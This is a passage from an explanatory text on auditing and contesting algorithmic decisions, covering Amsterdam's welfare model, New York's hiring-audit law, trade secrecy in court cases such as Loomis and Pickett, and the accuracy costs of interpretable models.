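The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. If the groups differ in the share of people who warrant investigation, reducing one gap tends to widen another. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly.

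The city then retrained the model, giving more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less to the opposite cases. On the earlier applications, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationals. But it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct.

From June to August 2023 the city used the new model on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but was not noticeably better at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversal. The city could no longer compare the model with its caseworkers, because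 the model had completely replaced their first screening. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes Smart Check as out of use.

The city's measurements worked as an audit should, since they revealed a harmful model within months and the city acted on the result. A correction also needs testing on new cases, because the retrained model had looked fair on old ones.

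The journalists saw less of Amsterdam's data than of Rotterdam's, but could answer more questions. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals for eight demographic categories. Those totals included the outcomes of investigations, which Rotterdam had withheld. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, though they saw no sign of manipulation and the results largely matched internal reports.

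According to an *MIT Technology Review* feature that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart thought the project threatened welfare recipients' rights in a way that no technical adjustment could fix. People can object to using such a system at all, even if an audit shows that it meets a standard.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

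The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% threshold. But the city's law sets no threshold, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure, though other discrimination laws may still apply. The audits cover only race and sex, so a personality test that screened out people with bipolar disorder, as Kyle Behm suspected of the one he took, could still have a ratio of 1 for every group.

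For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would have to audit it. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered, so an outsider can't distinguish an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

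For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting audits, and by early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits. Of these audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with *Null Compliance*, which found that nearly all the ratios in its smaller sample were above 0.8, because one audit contains many ratios. Both samples probably make the tools look better than they are, because employers with bad results have more reason not to publish them.

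Many of the ratios are also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If x applicants are missing this information, a group's true selection rate lies between

selected ÷ (applied + x) and (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

on the extreme assumption that all x people belong to that group. Suppose that 50 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all were women and none advanced, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150 and the impact ratio would fall to 0.53. If all were women and all advanced, it would rise to 1.2. On this assumption, 70% of the ratios in the sample could be below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the missing people had the same demographic mix as the rest, the figure was 28%. The true number is unknown, but the published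 ratios are clearly less precise than they look.

Some audits revealed little about how the tool treated the employer's real applicants. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes none of its own decisions, even if it uses a stricter cut-off than the others. Another 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, which would make any tool look unbiased.

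### The state inspects the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, between July 2023 and June 2025. The state auditors called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

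The state auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not followed its own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office, which had the expertise it lacked. It had also taken the 32 companies from researchers' lists of published audits, so it checked only employers that had already met the law's most visible requirement by publishing an audit.

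The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The first point is weak because most complaints were misdirected and candidates seldom know whether a tool falls under the law. *Null Compliance* had criticized the law for giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller concluded instead that the department could look for violations but rarely did.

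The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to train staff, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. That may change under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. A small regulator that cannot afford its own specialists could share some with other agencies.

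Two other state audits examined how public bodies manage AI. New York's comptroller looked at four state agencies and found in April 2025 that the state's agencies had too little guidance on using AI, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a later audit of New York City, which relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A reviewer can use a complete list of tools to decide where to start, but can't tell from it whether any of them treats people fairly. The Dutch regulator went further in its Uber investigation and examined how the company had decided to deactivate drivers.

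### Who chooses the auditor

Under Local Law 144, the auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company. But the employer chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different auditor the next year. Some of the 17 potential violations the comptroller identified concerned auditors' independence. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. This is suspicious but inconclusive, since an employer whose tool failed might not have published the audit.

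A regulator could remove much of the pressure on auditors by assigning them to employers and collecting the fee from the employer. It could also require employers to submit every completed audit, including unfavourable ones. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive run by the enforcement agency, in a format that researchers' software can read. Some employers now replace an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and with an archive they could no longer do this unnoticed.

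Reviewers whom the deployer does not pay can have interests too. Gerchick and one of her five co-authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick's sample. Journalists have a reason to prefer a striking result. Readers can allow for such interests more easily if the reviewer publishes the method and data. Lighthouse Reports published its code, and Gerchick and colleagues published their code and a dataset of the audits.

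### Records scattered among several firms

In the lender's case, the credit bureau knows why a rent history is missing, the developer knows how the model treats it, and the lender knows whom it refused. None of the three can explain the gap alone. If the bureau updates its files every month and keeps no old copies, a reviewer a year later may not be able to find out what data the system had on any applicant.

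Hiring software has the same problem. Most employers lease it from a vendor, which usually holds the training data and the details of how the model works, while the employer decides how much weight to give the score. *Null Compliance* points out that Local Law 144 puts duties only on employers, because the city has no power over developers based elsewhere. An employer can therefore be required to commission an audit without having the data for it. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify when the employer had first used the tool, and in 62% they could not identify which job it was for. Without a version number, they also could not tell whether a change in results from one year to the next came from the software or from the applicants.

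Records can be inadequate even when one organisation controls the whole system. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 versions shared only 70% of their inputs, so testing the later version would not reliably explain why the city had investigated somebody in 2018. Amsterdam kept unusually good documentation, but when Lighthouse Reports asked it to rerun parts of its analysis, it could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets.

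A useful record of one decision would contain the data as they stood that day, the source of each item, the model version, the score and the cut-off, and what any human reviewer saw and did. All the firms involved would file their parts under the same reference number. A deployer can require this in its contracts, and a legislature can impose the duty on whichever firm holds the information. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs automatically and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For hiring and credit, these duties do not apply until December 2027. Six months may be too short, since the French drivers' complaint took about six years.

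Keeping records longer reduces privacy, especially if they include data on race or health. A deployer could store such data separately and release them only for a review, or keep a random sample of complete records longer than the rest. But a sample would not help a person whose own file had been deleted.

### One decision in a sound system

Suppose the lender corrects how it treats missing rent histories and now refuses 10% of reliable borrowers in both groups. A new audit finds no gap between the groups, but the system still wrongly refuses 80 people in each, and the audit can't identify them. The earlier gap also didn't prove that any particular refusal was wrong, since 150 of the 390 people refused in group B would have defaulted.

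Error rates can still help an individual get their case reviewed. In Amsterdam's first test, about 40% of the Dutch applicants whom the model flagged had done nothing that warranted investigation. Someone facing a real investigation because of such a flag could reasonably ask an official to look at her file with an open mind, but she would need evidence about her own case to clear herself.

People therefore need a way to appeal that does not depend on the result of an audit. The person deciding the appeal should consider new evidence, and should not reject the appeal because the system is accurate overall. Audits and appeals can also support each other. If several successful appeals involve missing rent histories, an auditor knows to test how the system handles them. Once the auditor confirms the fault, the lender can search its records for everyone affected and write to them, including those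 who never appealed.

Some mistakes are too rare for an audit to detect. Removing somebody else's missed payment from one applicant's file would barely change the statistics for 10,000 decisions, but it would get her the loan.

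## Trade secrecy and access to the system

A lender may refuse a reviewer's request for its model by claiming that the model is a trade secret. Sometimes the lender has not seen the model's inner workings either. SAS, which produces the EVAAS teacher ratings, would not show its algorithms even to the Houston schools that used them. Regulators can usually insist on access, but other reviewers may have to go to court, and judges have disagreed about how much weight secrecy deserves.

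### What can be a trade secret

EU law sets three conditions for a trade secret, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quoted in the case about CK's phone contract. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know the secret or have easy access to it, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American definitions are similar. For example, the one in Texas public-records law, which the Texas Attorney General applies, also requires reasonable precautions and information that is valuable because others don't know it. No office checks such claims in advance, so a company can call almost anything a trade secret until somebody disputes it.

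Source code is the clearest candidate for trade secret protection. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court accepted that the code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program, was a trade secret. Its developer, Cybergenetics, had patented the program, but the patent documents do not include the code. A model's weights can also qualify because, like code, they are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Training data can qualify as a collection even if every entry is public, because the EU definition covers how information is put together.

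A threshold is a weaker candidate for trade secrecy. Competitors could learn from a lender's cut-off of 500 how much risk it accepts, but applicants may be able to work out the cut-off by comparing their letters. The preamble to the EU directive on trade secrets says that the directive should not affect people's right to see and correct data about themselves, so a lender cannot use it to hide a missed payment in an applicant's file.

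Trade secret law mainly protects information from people who would take or exploit it improperly. To withhold that information from a court, the owner also needs a privilege, a rule that lets someone withhold evidence the court could otherwise demand.

### Rewarding investment

The commercial argument for secrecy runs as follows:

1. Good decision software is expensive to develop.
2. Companies will not pay for it if competitors can copy the result.
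3. Showing the system to affected people or their reviewers would let competitors copy it.
4. So a duty to show it would leave deployers with worse software.

Cybergenetics has told courts that it invested millions of dollars in TrueAllele, according to Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping Trial*. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, said in Pickett's case that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that the code would be valuable to them.

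The third premise is the weakest. A reviewer who must keep the code confidential and does not work for a competitor gives competitors no advantage. According to PR Newswire's *DC Court Rules STRmix Source Code Inspection Is Available, But Unnecessary* (2019), the owners of STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, show its code to defence experts on request, and STRmix is still widely used.

The second premise is also doubtful where the state is the main customer. The legal scholar Natalie Ram argues that criminal justice software does not need trade secrecy to attract enough innovation, according to Written Description (2017), a blog about intellectual property research. Governments could fund the software through grants or prizes, or develop it themselves. New York City's medical examiner did the latter with a DNA program called FST, though it turned out to have serious faults.

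### Preventing gaming

If people know what a system rewards, some of them will supply it without becoming what the deployer is looking for. The scores will then predict less, and honest applicants may lose out to dishonest ones. How far this is true depends on the feature:

| Kind of feature | Example | Likely effect of publishing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| People can fake it | An income that nobody verifies | More false statements, until the deployer checks them |
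| People can change it without changing what it stands for | The number of credit cards someone holds | The feature becomes a poorer sign of reliability |
| People can only really change it | Payments that other lenders record | More people pay on time |
| People cannot change it | Age or past convictions | None |

If the applicant with 470 points knew the lender's formula, for example, she could enter an income of 2,500 euros instead of 2,200 and pass. The lender could prevent this by asking for a payslip. She could less easily fake a record of paying on time, because that record comes from other companies. If she improves it by paying her bills, the lender has no reason to object.

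The argument is therefore much stronger for some systems than for others. COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which a defendant cannot change, although he might slant his answers in the interview that supplies some of the other information. Reading TrueAllele's source code would not let anyone change the DNA they left on a gun. Fraud detection is the hardest case. If a benefits agency announced that it investigated only claims above 800 euros, it would soon receive many claims just below that amount. It could publish the general criteria, keep the exact thresholds secret and check some claims at random, so that no claimant could be sure of avoiding investigation.

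The risk of gaming is a reason to withhold information from people who could use it to cheat, but not from a regulator or an expert whom the law binds to secrecy.

### Protecting other people's data

A deployer can argue that it has to refuse access to protect the other people whose records were used to build the system, since they have not agreed to let a stranger read about their debts or health. But an affected person often needs only the rule, and a formula with two weights reveals nothing about anybody. Large models are less safe to disclose, because an attacker can sometimes recover individual records from the weights. The deployer can remove names before handing data over, although members of a small group may still be easy to recognise.

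EVAAS compared the progress of a Houston teacher's students with the statewide average, so a teacher who wanted to recalculate her score would have needed test results for other people's children across Texas. A reviewer bound to secrecy could do the calculation for her without giving her those results.

### Loomis and the Houston teachers

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The presentence report included his COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk on all three of the tool's scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's past behaviour under supervision and the scores, and imposed two consecutive sentences totalling six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

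Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, would not disclose how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether the judge had relied on accurate information, as due process requires. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have disputed any of them or offered evidence that the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

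The court did limit the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not determine whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Any report that contains them must also warn the judge that:

- the developer has kept secret how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study of how well it works in Wisconsin;
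- some studies have questioned whether it classes too many minority offenders as high-risk; and
- its users must keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.

The list of answers let Loomis check the facts about himself. For example, it recorded twelve previous arrests, and he could have objected if there had been fewer. But he could not find out how much each arrest counted or whether the program had calculated his score properly. The warnings do not help with this, because a judge who knows the weights are secret still cannot tell whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

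The Houston teachers had more success in court. In some years, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the school district measured it with EVAAS where it could. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined "ineffective" by EVAAS scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test and could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had held that this denied the controllers due process, even though they knew how the laboratory generally worked.

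The judge in Houston considered a score accurate if SAS had calculated it according to its own algorithm, from the right data and with properly tested software. Teachers could not check any of this, even though a hundredth of a point could change a teacher's rating. He therefore refused to reject their claim without a trial, but he did not order SAS to disclose anything. He wrote that when a public agency makes such important decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

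The judge dismissed the teachers' other claims, including their argument that EVAAS was too poor a measure to use at all. The district needed only a rational basis for using it, which is a very lenient test. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes how a court in Tennessee had applied the same test and upheld ratings for a physical education teacher and an art teacher that depended on their whole schools' results in other subjects. Due process might therefore entitle a teacher to check that SAS had calculated her score correctly, without entitling her to a better measure.

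Differences in the evidence and the stage of each case help reconcile the two rulings. Loomis's score depended largely on facts about him, which he could check, whereas a teacher's score depended on data about everyone else. Both deployers said that the score was only one factor. The Wisconsin court believed the sentencing judge, but the judge in Houston did not believe the school district, because it had targets for removing teachers. He was also deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had to read the evidence in the teachers' favour. It is still odd that the teachers, who faced dismissal, got a chance to have the whole policy overturned when Loomis, who faced prison, got a list of warnings.

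### Should criminal courts recognise the privilege?

Rebecca Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), argues that trade secrets should have no privilege in criminal cases. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson summarises the historical part of Wexler's argument in a review for the online journal Jotwell. Courts at first recognised no such privilege, and when lawyers drafted one in the twentieth century, they meant it for civil cases, in which the parties may be competitors. In 1991 California became the first state to extend it to criminal cases, and did so to keep secrets from the public, not from defendants. An appeal court first used it to stop a defendant from obtaining information behind the evidence against him in 2015.

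The rest of the argument is that the privilege gives the developer little extra protection but can stop a defendant from discovering an error that would clear him. A man accused of murder is unlikely to compete with the developer of DNA software, and courts can already refuse irrelevant or abusive requests and forbid lawyers and experts to pass on what they learn.

Defenders of the privilege reply that companies will invest less without it. They can also argue that defendants do not need the code. In the 2015 case, Martell Chubbs sought the code of TrueAllele, Cybergenetics's DNA analysis program. According to Midpage's *People v. Chubbs*, the court found that Cybergenetics had disclosed enough about its method, that published studies had validated it, and that Chubbs had not shown how the code would help him. Such studies are good evidence that a program works, even without its code, because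 researchers give it DNA mixtures from known people and check whether it identifies the right ones.

But a study tests only the version of the software that the researchers used. Upturn, which campaigns for fairness in the use of technology, told the court in Pickett's case that the version used against him was newer than every study Cybergenetics had cited. It was also hard for Chubbs to say exactly how the code would help him without having read it.

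### What courts have done about forensic software

In 2016, a federal judge ordered New York City to let the defence examine the code of FST, the city's DNA program. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that the examination revealed a serious flaw that tended to make the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt. Upturn added that the code did not carry out the method that the validation studies had tested, a kind of fault that such studies cannot rule out. The city replaced FST with STRmix, whose makers have acknowledged errors that affected 60 cases in Australia.

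These discoveries influenced the outcome of Pickett's case. TrueAllele had linked him to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting in Jersey City, and the trial judge had denied his expert access to the code. The Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court reversed that decision. Under its ruling, when prosecutors rely on new software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need may examine the code and the records of its testing and known bugs, under an order that protects the developer. To assess that need, a judge considers the experts' reasons, how specific the request is, how the secret could be protected and any other relevant factors. Unlike Chubbs, Pickett did not have to identify a likely fault.

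Other courts have ruled differently. In 2019 a judge in Washington, D.C. refused to order prosecutors to provide STRmix's code, reasoning that the defence could get it by asking the owners. Cybergenetics' website lists a Georgia case, with a hearing in February 2026, in which the court denied access to TrueAllele's code. In March 2026 a federal appeals court held that TrueAllele was reliable enough for use at trial, according to Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports more than fifty trial rulings and nine appeals in the company's favour.

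Those figures concern whether a jury may hear the evidence. A court can find a program reliable even if nobody outside the company has read its code, so the number of such rulings does not show that the code is sound. Wexler's solution would require courts to change their position or legislators to pass a law. Bills in Congress have twice included her proposal, according to her curriculum vitae (2025).

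### The European answer

Dun & Bradstreet Austria relied on trade secrecy when it refused to tell CK more about her credit score. Austrian law supported the refusal, since it generally denied people access to their own data if this would compromise a business secret. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. The interests must be weighed in each case, and a national legislature cannot settle the result in advance.

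The data protection authority or a court, not the company, has to examine the disputed information and decide the matter. It should look for a way to inform the affected person without infringing anyone else's rights. The Court added that protecting those rights should not result in refusing to tell her anything.

Suppose the lender claims that its 50-point penalty for a missed payment is a trade secret. The authority could let the lender withhold the number but require it to tell the applicant that she would have passed without the missed payment. If she needed the number to contest the decision, the authority could order the lender to disclose that too.

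The authority therefore acts as a surrogate reviewer. It is independent of the lender, sees what the applicant cannot, and judges on her behalf what she needs to know. The GDPR gives it the power to demand the information and binds its staff to secrecy, even after they leave. But its task under the ruling is narrow. The Vienna court had also asked whether the authority should check that the company's explanation was true. This was a good question, since CK's supposedly excellent score did not fit the refusal, but the Court of Justice answered only that the authority must weigh the interests. An authority with the formula and CK's data could easily repeat the calculation under its general powers of investigation, though the ruling does not oblige it to.

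The procedure may also be slow. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access*, the ruling gives the authorities more work and is likely to raise further questions about when and how companies should consult them. If a lender claimed secrecy in response to every request, a small office could receive more cases than it could handle.

### Ways to review a secret system

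Most confidential reviews in American courts rely on a protective order, which lets named people see information and allows the court to punish them if they disclose it. The judge need not first decide whether the information is a trade secret. The Sedona Conference, an American legal research institute, says a credible and specific claim is enough for protection.

The order that Pickett's lawyers proposed would have given their expert the code on a computer with no outside connections. He could have used whatever software he needed and copied relevant lines into his report, which the court would have kept sealed. Nobody with a stake in a competing product could have taken part. Such a review can show that a program does not do what its developer claims, but the expert may not warn other defendants, who must each obtain their own order. Outsiders could examine FST freely only after the judge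 lifted the order covering its code and the news organisation ProPublica published it.

Cybergenetics offered a much more restrictive, closed inspection. The company would choose the time and place, watch the expert and film him. He could take notes only by hand and would have to surrender them afterwards, a condition the company later dropped. He would automatically owe a million dollars for any breach. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, who had already reviewed the code of FST and STRmix, objected that he could not run the program or email specialists in biology and statistics. He doubted that any expert would accept the liability.

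An inspection on those terms might reveal an obvious mistake in the code, but not how the program behaves. Perlin estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years at ten lines an hour. He argued from this that the defence did not need the code, but the estimate is a better reason to let an expert search and test the code by computer.

In a secure room, a reviewer can test a system without taking away its code or the names of the people in its records. She runs the system on real records, on a computer that she cannot copy from, and staff check her results before she leaves with them. The statistics she takes away are enough to compare how a lender treats two groups. The journalists who studied Amsterdam's welfare model could have used such a room to run their own tests instead of relying on the city's figures. The reviewer still needs evidence that the software in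 the room is the version that made the decisions. If staff withhold figures about very small groups to protect privacy, she may also be unable to report a fault that affects only a few people.

Cryptography can help with the question of versions. Before it decides any applications, the lender puts its complete rule f, including the code, weights and cut-off, through a standard function H together with a long random number r:

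c = H(f, r)

The lender publishes the result, c. Nobody can work out the rule from c, and in practice the lender cannot find a different rule that gives the same c. When the lender later uses an applicant's data x to reach a decision y, it also produces a zero-knowledge proof that it knows some f and r for which H(f, r) = c and f(x) = y. The applicant can check the proof on her computer without learning anything else about f.

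The applicant then knows that the lender applied the rule it had committed to and did not invent a special one for her, but she does not know what the rule is or whether it is fair. The proof would also be valid if x contained somebody else's missed payment. Of the things the judge in Houston wanted teachers to be able to check, the proof would cover only whether the company had followed its own program, not whether it had used the right data or whether the program was free of bugs. Proofs also require a lot of extra computing for large models.

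Combining the methods would achieve more. A regulator could test the lender's rule in a secure room, confirm that it matches c, and publish its conclusions. Each applicant's proof would then show that the lender decided her case with the rule the regulator examined.

### A review that the affected person may not see

A Florida judge sentenced a man named Gardner to death based partly on a report that included information his lawyers had not seen. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that this denied him due process, because he had no chance to deny or explain the information. A Wisconsin court later added that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a report about himself. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted both points in Loomis's case, but thought it was enough for Loomis to see the scores and the answers.

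A confidential review can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the authority examines the lender's system and tells the applicant only that the refusal was proper. She cannot tell whether the authority checked the missed payment against her bank records or merely repeated the lender's arithmetic, so she cannot spot a mistake in the review or judge whether to appeal. She has to trust the authority much as she had to trust the lender, although the authority has no interest in refusing her.

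The authority could reduce this disadvantage without revealing the formula by telling her which of her data it checked and against what evidence, which tests it ran, and what it did not examine. If she learned that the authority had taken the missed payment from the lender's file without checking it, she would know what to dispute.

The EU directive on trade secrets requires courts hearing lawsuits about the misuse of such secrets to give at least one person from each side, and their lawyers, access to even the most confidential documents. The ruling in CK's case does not guarantee this access to people who ask for an explanation. If it did, an applicant could read the formula under a duty of confidentiality and check it against what she knows about her own finances.

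## What explanation and review cost in money, time and accuracy

A deployer with no secrets to protect can still object that a model simple enough to follow makes more mistakes, that it has to pay staff to write explanations and check files, or that people wait longer for a decision. These burdens don't always increase together. For example, a lender that switches to a simple model may lose some accuracy but spend less on explaining its refusals.

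Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 automated decisions a year and wrongly denies somebody money in 4% of them. Each of those 4,000 errors causes 1,500 euros of harm.

### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that an agency need not give up accuracy to use a model people can understand. She was writing mainly about structured data, such as tables listing people's age, income and past convictions. With such data, she argued, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared.

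When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods they tried differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to understand the model made a bigger difference, because the team could find and correct errors in the data and try again. Rudin also pointed out that three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 items. If staff mistype 1% of those items, nearly three quarters of defendants will have at least one mistake in their file.

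In 2018, Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model. She thought companies preferred opaque models partly because they couldn't charge much for a model made up of only three rules.

### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

Complex models have improved a lot since then. One of the strongest interpretable alternatives is the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains, an EBM adds up separate contributions from the inputs, so a lender could draw a curve showing how much each level of income adds to a score. The older opaque alternatives are boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. The newest are tabular foundation models, large networks trained on many tables that can then make predictions about a new one.

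*TabArena* (2025) compares prediction methods on 51 real datasets. One of its measures is how far the best method's error on a dataset falls below a given method's error, as a percentage, averaged over all the datasets. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new foundation model, gives the results as of November 2026:

| Method, after tuning | Gap to the best method, 2025 | Gap to the best method, November 2026 |
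|---|---|---|
| EBM (interpretable) | 15.0% | 21.2% |
| Linear formula (interpretable) | 31.4% | 34.6% |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 7.8–9.4% | 16.9–18.1% |

A gap of 21% is a relative difference in error, not 21 more wrong decisions in every hundred. For yes-or-no predictions, the error is the share of pairs that a model ranks in the wrong order, such as by rating a borrower who defaults as safer than one who repays. If an EBM gets 10% of pairs wrong, a method with 21% less error gets 7.9% wrong. The best method varies between datasets, and a deployer has to choose one in advance. Even LimiX-2, which came closest to the best on average, was 3.3% behind. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical advantage of foundation models over boosted trees at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy.

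On some data the gap almost disappears. In TabArena's results for one set of credit records, an EBM ranked 86.5% of pairs correctly, the best methods 86.7% and a linear formula 84.1%. An EBM narrowly came first on another dataset, "Is this a good customer". *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a near tie on health survey data, with an EBM scoring 0.843 and a foundation model 0.844. The EBM took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes. But on a TabArena dataset about molecular activity, the best method's error was 14% lower than the EBM's.

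The loss of accuracy also depends on which simple model the deployer picks. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting categories, came close to boosted trees on one dataset, scoring 0.701 against 0.716 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and boosted trees 0.974, but the paper's own interpretable network reached 0.955. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not predict which would do well. A deployer therefore has to try several, and methods designed to produce very short rules take significantly longer to train.

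Some designs make a foundation model partly understandable. The model in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) predicts from a weighted average of past cases, so a reviewer can see which cases counted and by how much, but not why the network treats them as similar. Across 55 datasets, its accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque version and about half a point below the strongest version.

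Text such as a job application is harder to handle because it contains no ready-made inputs like income. A "concept bottleneck" model first checks a text for certain concepts, then bases its decision on the results. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies this to hate speech, where the concepts might include personal threats or sarcasm. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concepts at several layers of the network instead of one stage near the end. In some of these systems a language model checks for the concepts, so a reviewer can learn that a text was classified as a threat but not why.

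*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and Oikarinen, 2026) reports that, on images, this approach was 3.9% less accurate on average than an opaque model when adapted to the data in question, and 9.8% less accurate when not adapted. These figures are only a rough guide to how much accuracy an employer would lose by screening written applications this way.

### When the complex model really is better

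Suppose the agency's 4% error rate comes from a complex model, and the best interpretable model would get 5% of decisions wrong. Switching would add 1,000 errors and 1.5 million euros of harm a year. The people affected by those errors could reasonably object to a right to explanation that forced the switch, and the premise in *The Right to Explanation* that the cost must be tolerable supports their objection. The interpretable model would do as well as the complex one only if people corrected at least 1,000 more of its errors, which could happen if many of them came from one bad rule that anyone could see.

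The agency should first have to show, on its own cases, how much more accurate the complex model is than the simple one, since the published gaps range from almost nothing to very large. It can also use the complex model to improve the simple one, which Rudin accepted as a use of opaque models. If the two disagree mostly about seasonal workers, for example, staff can find out what the simple model lacks and add it.

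If a gap remains, the agency has a good reason to keep the complex model, but also money to spend on checking it. An agency that defends an opaque system because it prevents 1.5 million euros of harm cannot easily claim that it can't afford an audit that costs about a twentieth as much.

### Reviewing every file, appeals or a sample

Now suppose that reviewing a file costs 40 euros and that a reviewer catches four in five errors. The agency could review every file, review only appeals, or audit 2,000 files chosen at random. Suppose that 5% of the people it wronged would appeal, and that for each of them, four people it rightly refused would appeal too. Suppose also that half of all errors have the same cause, such as a rule that mishandles seasonal work. Once the auditors find that cause, the agency can correct every decision it affected.

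| Policy | Cost of review (euros) | Errors corrected | Remaining harm (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
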